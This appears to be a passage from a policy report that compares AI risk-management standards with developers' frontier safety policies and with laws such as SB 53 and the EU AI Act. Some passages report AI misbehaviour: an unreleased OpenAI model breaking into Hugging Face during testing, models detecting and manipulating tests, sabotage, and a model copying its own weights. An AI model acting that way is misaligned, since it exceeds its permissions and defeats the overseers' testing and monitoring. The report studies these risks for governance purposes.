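Convincing evidence that a company shaped a standard would include the company's comment, a later draft that adopted it, and some reason to think the committee wouldn't have made the change anyway. JTC 21's working documents are confidential, so outsiders rarely see even the company's comment.

Marta Janczarski of Microsoft had edited ISO/IEC 42001 in SC 42 and also edited the corresponding JTC 21 project. An unnamed expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US companies pushed hard to use the standard for the AI Act. Others objected. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that the standard deals with organisations and the act with products, and that the two don't fit together well. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what suited the act and change the rest.

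The Commission then ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the act's quality-management requirement, because the two define risk differently and give the management system a different purpose. If the unnamed expert is right about what the companies wanted, they did not get it. The result was EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) includes a statement from ANEC that its experts contributed from the beginning.

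They may still have won many smaller points. A researcher could compare EN 18286 with ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause to see what survived from the older standard, though this would not show who argued for keeping it. The Commission accepts that once it has cited a harmonised standard, the standard forms part of EU law, so the public has a right of access to it.

SC 42 seems to have inherited its disputed definition of risk without thinking hard about it, rather than adopting it because of industry capture. The definition follows ISO 31000, and an expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody in SC 42 had challenged it until the question came up in JTC 21. The definition still benefited companies, and the same expert said it would have let them weigh people's rights against profit.

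Inheritance of this kind is probably the most important form of influence. CEN and CENELEC said that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. Six of the seven ISO/IEC standards with a named editor had an editor from a company. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, said that a company can also submit its internal policy when a project opens. Later contributors have to argue for changes to a text that the company already complies with.

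Inherited provisions can also make a text stronger, as they did at the Cyber Risk Institute. Financial firms wrote the new objectives, but the provision on emergent risks came from NIST, a public agency that had already decided to cover the subject.

The most telling evidence from the EDM Association is that the published controls kept their 2024 wording, although the group had invited comments on its draft. Perhaps nobody proposed a control on unintended abilities, or the group rejected one, or it covered the subject in the longer specifications. A lack of proposals would point to a lack of expertise, while a rejection might point to industry capture.

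### Capture or ordinary expertise?

No company has a vote on NIST's overlays, yet the published outline concentrates on attackers and access rather than tests for dangerous abilities. This doesn't fit the idea that companies kept such tests out of these texts to protect themselves, because the texts they control least should then be the most likely to contain them. Security specialists wrote the outline, starting from a security catalogue, just as the data specialists in the EDM Association's groups started from a data framework.

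Banks also lack an obvious motive. Most of them buy their models, so a rule requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities and share the results would cost banks little and give them useful information. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have more to lose because they also develop models. They helped write the original cloud framework in 2021, but it covered sensitive data then.

JTC 21's remit leaves little room for the subject in any case. The Commission asked it for standards on high-risk systems, which the AI Act identifies by their use. Legislators dealt with the capabilities of general-purpose models elsewhere in the act and left the details to a separate code of practice. Companies seem to have had privileged access to that process. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, model developers attended workshops with the people leading the drafting, and other interested groups did not.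 Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports a later claim by the same group and the campaigners LobbyControl that technology companies lobbied the Commission to weaken the code.

Industry capture is still possible. White and Larsson (2025), in *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, say that standards come from conflict and compromise between interests and don't inevitably serve a single cause. Companies can therefore weaken a text without anyone planning it. According to Hallensleben, many participants prefer standards that describe good practice to ones that authorities can enforce. If each of them softens the one requirement that would cost their employer most, the final text may contain very few firm requirements.

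The Commission rightly argues that industry knowledge is indispensable. People who have never trained a model would write poor tests for one, and the companies that have to follow a standard can tell its drafters which parts are impractical. But that expertise varies. A bank's head of data knows why lineage records go wrong, and may know nothing about models that behave differently when tested. White and Larsson want academics to take part much more than they do now, which would help, because some of them study such models.

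The remedies differ too. If the main problem is capture, committees need public minutes and fewer company votes. If it is a lack of expertise, they need more people who test models. Many of those people work for AI developers, so adding them might increase the industry's share of the membership.

An outsider could easily find out which problem the EDM Association has by proposing a control in a comment on the draft. The control would require a company to test its most capable models for abilities outside their intended use, or to obtain the developer's results. The group's reasons for accepting or rejecting it would be better evidence than another count of who attends.

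## How do the extended standards compare with AI developers' frontier safety policies?

AI developers' frontier safety policies already call for the kind of test missing from CDMC+AI. Each policy names a few kinds of catastrophe, describes the model capabilities that would make each one more likely, and commits the developer to act if a model reaches them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish such policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that twelve had done so and six had not.

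### From a threshold to a decision

One of OpenAI's two policies, the voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It sets two *capability thresholds*, High and Critical, which are levels of ability at which OpenAI must strengthen its safeguards or stop. OpenAI can release a model that reaches High only if it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development.

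In May 2026 the company added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of the older policy to legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

The newer policy has three tiers for cyberattacks. A model at the lowest tier offers help that attackers could mostly get elsewhere. A model at the middle tier removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model at the top tier, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown security holes in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

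Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests that it can easily repeat for many models. A low score can rule out a new tier, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached one, so OpenAI also considers other evidence, such as attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model. It treats the abilities it finds as a minimum, because users may later get more out of the model with better tools. OpenAI then considers the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards. If it considers that risk too high, it won't release the model without further safeguards.

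This process delayed a model called Astra in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the company paused work on it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. Two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI compared the process to its preparations in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. The delay was short, but it came from a finding about the model's abilities, which a check on data or access wouldn't have produced.

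*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a failure of the same approach. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which takes about 20% more computing power. It also said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023.

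Organisations apply baseline security controls to every system without first estimating how capable it is, so a bad estimate doesn't leave a model unprotected.

### Anthropic's arguments and reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has thresholds for four kinds of model:

- one that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons
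- one that could replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind
- one with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- one that could automate research in important fields, starting with AI itself

None of these is specific to carrying out cyberattacks, the ability that made OpenAI pause Astra. The two companies could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold.

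The research threshold shows how hard it is to define an ability precisely, and Anthropic has revised its definition twice since February. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its researchers and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. If developers normally tripled both their computing power and the efficiency with which they use it each year, the yearly gain would be ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

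The sabotage threshold deals with misalignment directly. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose models cross it should make a strong argument that the models won't carry out such sabotage. The evidence could include limits on what the models can access, monitoring of their work, tests showing that they can't sabotage anything unnoticed, and signs that they aren't inclined to deceive people. The extended standards don't require this sort of evidence about a model's behaviour. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, which would weaken some of that evidence.

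Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It describes the evidence on each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At least 200 employees see the full report, which makes it harder for the company to leave something important out of the public version. Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers models that have crossed the research threshold and the public version omits important information.

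### When a developer changes its promises

A developer can rewrite its frontier safety policy much faster than a standards body can revise a standard. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, whereas ISO reviews its standards every five years. Frequent revision lets a company respond to new evidence, but also drop promises that have become burdensome.

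Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold once the required safeguards were in place. If the company couldn't put them in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy went further and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

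The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model mainly if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic needs to catch up.

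The argument is reasonable, since a pause by one company might not reduce the total risk by much. But if several developers used it at once, each would have a reason to continue because the others were continuing. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lead developers to collectively weaken their standards. Anthropic's first promise also applies only when the company has clear evidence of its lead, which it will rarely have in a close race. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

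### Oxford's comparison with the risk standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, October 2025) compares the frontier safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 and its AI version, ISO/IEC 23894. It excludes ISO/IEC 42001 but draws on other safety standards where they help.

| Stage | Risk standards | Frontier safety policies |
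|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Top management is accountable and provides resources; a separate body oversees its work | Named officers or committees decide; most policies are unclear about resources |
| Risk criteria | The organisation defines consequences and likelihood | Developers set thresholds of ability, mostly in words, and seldom give reasons |
| Identification | A broad search for sources of risk, events and people affected | Mostly a fixed list of catastrophic risks |
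| Analysis | Several methods, leading to an estimate of severity and likelihood | Mainly tests of the model |
| Evaluation | Compare the risk with the criteria and record the result | Compare the model's ability with the threshold and decide about release |
| Treatment | Choose, justify and plan measures, then judge the residual risk | Specific measures, such as misuse filters and gradual release; only some policies mention residual risk |

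Thresholds make the policies more concrete than the standards. Under ISO 31000, a company that finds a serious risk can consider treatments, do more analysis or keep its existing controls. Meta's policy linked its thresholds to decisions to stop development, withhold a model or release it. An outsider who knew the test result could predict the decision and notice if Meta did something else.

Several policies also specify when a developer must test more thoroughly. Microsoft first looked for early signs of a dangerous ability and ran deeper tests if it found any. This lets a developer save its most expensive tests for the models that need them. Ziosi and colleagues rarely found triggers for deeper testing in general risk standards. Google also gave models extra tools during tests, so that the results would reflect what users could build with the models.

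The policies also cover testing by outsiders, which risk standards seldom mention. OpenAI's policy referred to third-party evaluations and to outside attempts to break its safeguards. The company has since gone further. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover, among other things, conflicts of interest and how disputes are settled.

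The standards are better than the policies at making a company explain its reasoning. Most of the five policies never defined risk. OpenAI used *marginal risk*, the extra risk a model adds compared with a baseline, and Microsoft seemed to do the same. The choice of baseline matters a great deal because, if a competitor has already released a dangerous model, a second one may add little marginal risk even though the total risk is high.

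Developers also gave few reasons for their thresholds. Anthropic, one of the most explicit, said it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Aviation regulators, by contrast, require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours (about 114,000 years of continuous flying).

A capability threshold doesn't show how much risk a company has accepted. Suppose a model crosses a threshold because it can significantly help someone make a biological weapon. That help might raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, or to 1 in 100. Both increases would fit the threshold's wording, although the second is 99 times as large. Ziosi and colleagues also found it unclear whether a given level meant the same amount of risk in biology as in AI research.

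The 2026 policies fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's newer policy includes in its definition any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI now estimates severity and probability for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not yet for manipulation. Its decision to release a model depends on residual risk, and Anthropic's Risk Reports must analyse it for each threat. But neither policy sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

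### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, has tried to measure how complete these policies are. Its researchers Stelling and colleagues scored twelve policies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Phrases like "may consider" earned lower marks than firm commitments. At least two other researchers reviewed the initial scores. The criteria fall into four main areas, which count equally.

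| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of all 12 | Best score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% | 54% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion. It would score 54% overall, three times the median. The gap is largest in governance, where companies can copy long-established practices from other industries. For example, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%.

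These scores measure companies' written policies, not whether or how well companies carried them out. A company could score well on thresholds by setting them so high that no dangerous model would cross them. xAI had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Anthropic's scores are also out of date because SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of its policy.

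The choice of criteria affects the ranking too. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Several SaferAI staff worked on Oxford's comparison, so the two studies' similar conclusions support each other less than they would if the teams were unrelated.

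The most important result is that no company scored above 10% for commitments to look for kinds of risk that nobody had identified. Developers test for unintended dangerous abilities, but only for those on their lists. The programming assistant from the first section would probably fail OpenAI's cyber tests, because hacking is on the list. An ability that no one had thought to list could go undetected under both the standards and the policies.

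### Which gaps can better standards fill?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al., April 2026), a survey, sorts problems like these into three kinds. Some exist because scientists haven't agreed on an answer. Others arise where practice in frontier AI conflicts with established risk management or poses a new challenge for it. In the rest, experts agree on what to do but organisations do it badly or not at all.

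Turning a hacking score into a probability of harm seems to be a problem of the first kind, because nobody has a reliable method. Defining the scope of a risk assessment is a problem of the second kind, because the standards start from a system's intended use and a general-purpose model has more than one. Documentation is closer to the third kind. According to the survey, developers have been uneven in adopting model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limits.

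Each kind needs a different remedy. A standards body can't write a good clause on estimating the probability of an AI-assisted attack until researchers know how to do it, though it could require companies to state how uncertain their estimates are. A standards body can also revise its own rules on scope. A regulator or a large customer may do more than a new standard to get developers to produce documentation they already know how to write. According to the survey, an area with few listed problems isn't necessarily in good shape, since researchers may not yet understand it well enough to identify them.

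### How crosswalks mislead

A crosswalk can save a company from proving the same measure twice. But each row shows only that two provisions cover the same topic, and the differences between them can matter more than that overlap.

The extended standards may differ from developers' frontier safety policies in legal force. A crosswalk might match ISO/IEC 42001's control on communicating incidents to the reporting rule in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The ISO control has a company plan how to tell users about incidents, while SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, normally within 15 days. A company could therefore satisfy the ISO control with a plan for notifying users and still break the law by failing to report an incident to the agency.

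Provisions with the same name can also cover different things. "Testing before release" could appear in every column of the table. Under OpenAI's policies, it means measuring whether a model can do something dangerous. In SP 800-53 it mostly means checking whether a system's security measures work, and in ISO/IEC 42001 it can mean checking a product against its written requirements. Three companies, each following a different one of these documents, could all mark the row complete, but only the one following OpenAI's policies might know whether its model could break into a power station's network.

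ISO's definitions of risk conflict with each other, and developers and lawmakers also define "catastrophic risk" differently. Anthropic uses the term for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. In SB 53, it covers certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A poisoning that killed 100 people with an AI model's help could therefore count as a catastrophe under the law but fall below the level Anthropic has in mind. Anthropic acknowledges this difference and addresses the legal definition in other documents. OpenAI likewise warns that its two policies may define catastrophic risk differently. A crosswalk could therefore mislead even when it compares policies from the same company.

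Standards are even harder to match to a policy that requires an argument instead of a control. Anthropic used to list the controls that each future safety level would require. It now considers such lists too rigid and prefers to specify what a developer must convincingly argue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, similarly argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a *safety case*, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable.

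A crosswalk could list every control in a safety case and still leave out the reasoning that connects them. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't copy its own weights because its network connection is too slow. If an engineer installed a faster connection, the controls would look the same, but the argument would no longer hold.

### Matching one commitment

The commitment that held up Astra is a good test of how closely the extended standards match developers' policies. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must not release a model at the Critical threshold until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. To match this commitment fully, the standards would need to include a measured level of dangerous ability, evidence that the safeguards work, and a ban on release until that evidence exists.

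| Framework | Nearest provision | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDMC+AI | Model quality controls and tolerance levels for outcomes | Absent | No dangerous ability to measure, and no duty to withhold a model |
| SP 800-53 | Authorisation before a system starts operating | Partial | An official can refuse permission, but no level of ability requires a refusal |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Control on deployment | Partial | The company must meet its requirements before release, but writes them itself |

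CDMC+AI's control on bias, drift and performance comes closest to this commitment. Astra could have scored well on all three, and better performance at finding security holes might even have counted in its favour. A company could set a tolerance for harmful outcomes, but the published controls don't require it to keep a model off the market until it has shown that the model will stay within that tolerance. "Absent" seems a fairer rating than "partial match", because the ban on release is the main point of the commitment.

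SP 800-53 requires a senior official to authorise a system before it goes into operation and to accept the risk it poses to the organisation, individuals and the country. That official could have refused to authorise Astra. But the official mainly relies on assessments of whether the system's security and privacy controls work, and a model that is very good at attacking other systems could pass all of them.

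Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company must have a deployment plan and ensure that it has met the appropriate requirements before release. This provision would fully match OpenAI's threshold if a developer's requirements included a similar one, and otherwise wouldn't match it at all. A crosswalk between documents can't show this variation because it has a single row for the standard, whichever company applies it.

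The two partial matches are the most likely to mislead. A consultant who counts every partial match as coverage would report that two of the three frameworks include OpenAI's commitment, and a customer might conclude that a certified developer withholds dangerous models. A better crosswalk would have a column for what each standard leaves out. NIST could also make its partial match a full one by telling officials, in the overlay for developers, not to authorise a model above a stated threshold until an independent team has tested its safeguards.

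Security commitments match the standards much better. OpenAI promises to encrypt the weights of unreleased models, require more than one person to approve access, and log that access in detail. SP 800-53 has controls for all of these measures, so an assessor could check them with the usual procedures.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, an industry project to turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria that third parties can assess. This is more useful than a crosswalk, but if Appia works only from the existing standards, its criteria will be clearer and still have the same gaps. It would do more good if it also took thresholds and tests from the developers' policies.

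### California's law

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. The framework must also cover thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights.

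OpenAI's newer policy, its framework under the law, has one sentence on standards for managing AI risk. OpenAI says its approach is "informed by emerging national and international AI risk management standards", and names ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It doesn't say which clauses it uses or what it would do differently without the standards.

The section on security is much more specific. It says that OpenAI's security and privacy programme follows ISO 27001 and three related standards, and mentions ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits. The difference is probably because the existing standards are more useful for security. A security team can apply ISO 27001 almost unchanged to model weights, while a team testing models for biological weapons risks would find very little in ISO/IEC 42001 about how to run the tests.

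Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, rather than in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues considered the framework less comprehensive than the voluntary policy in force at the time. OpenAI divides its documents similarly, and its older policy covers practices that go beyond what the law requires.

Frontier safety policies have a legal force that certificates lack. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If OpenAI released a model after finding that the residual risk was unacceptable, it would break a published commitment. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 that did the same would mainly risk losing its certificate.

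Fines for broken promises also give companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI's framework says that the company "may solicit" input from outside experts, so it could comply without consulting any. The law may not have caused this wording, since Stelling and colleagues found similar language throughout the voluntary policies. But a legislature that wants outside testing would be safer requiring the testing itself than a description of each company's approach to it.

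### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models dates from July 2025. Developers can sign it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, and those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. OpenAI's newer policy also serves as the public summary of its framework and uses the code's four categories of risk.

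The code requires more than the extended standards do. Developers write a report on each covered model, with the results of their risk assessment and their reasons for accepting the remaining risk. OpenAI says it will update a report if those reasons no longer hold, for example because further training has changed what the model can do. It says it will also consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. An ISO audit happens once a year and covers the organisation, so it could easily miss a change in one model between visits.

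The code also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. The standards lack this requirement, and SaferAI found it missing from the voluntary policies too. It is harder to tell how thoroughly developers do this testing. OpenAI's public summary mostly describes tests for threats the company has already identified, though the full framework it gives the AI Office may contain more.

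Signing a code of practice is one way for developers to show compliance until Europe has a harmonised standard for these models, but it doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would. The committee writing that standard will have to decide whether to start from the code or from an ISO text, and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that the choice will matter.

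GovAI describes developers' own policies as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The policies' influence made these laws practical, because companies had already tried thresholds and model tests. But a weakness shared by all the early policies, such as thresholds given without reasons, could easily have ended up in the laws.

### NIST's planned link to AI 800-1

NIST addresses dangerous abilities in AI 800-1, a draft on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, the second version of which came out in January 2025. It recommends that developers anticipate how people could misuse a model, measure that risk, protect the weights from theft, and manage the risk before release. Its content is much closer to a frontier safety policy than to SP 800-53.

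NIST's planned overlay for AI developers should connect SP 800-53 to AI 800-1. AI 800-1's advice on theft should be easy to map, since SP 800-53 already has dozens of relevant controls. For its advice on measuring misuse risk, the nearest existing controls are general ones on risk assessment and testing. If NIST only links the advice to these, the match will be partial and the crosswalk misleading. To avoid this, NIST would need to add new controls, such as a test of how much a model helps a novice attacker.

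Even a complete mapping to AI 800-1 would leave out misalignment, because that document deals with people who misuse models. The October 2026 guidance on control incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA partly covers misalignment, so NIST could map its controls to both documents.
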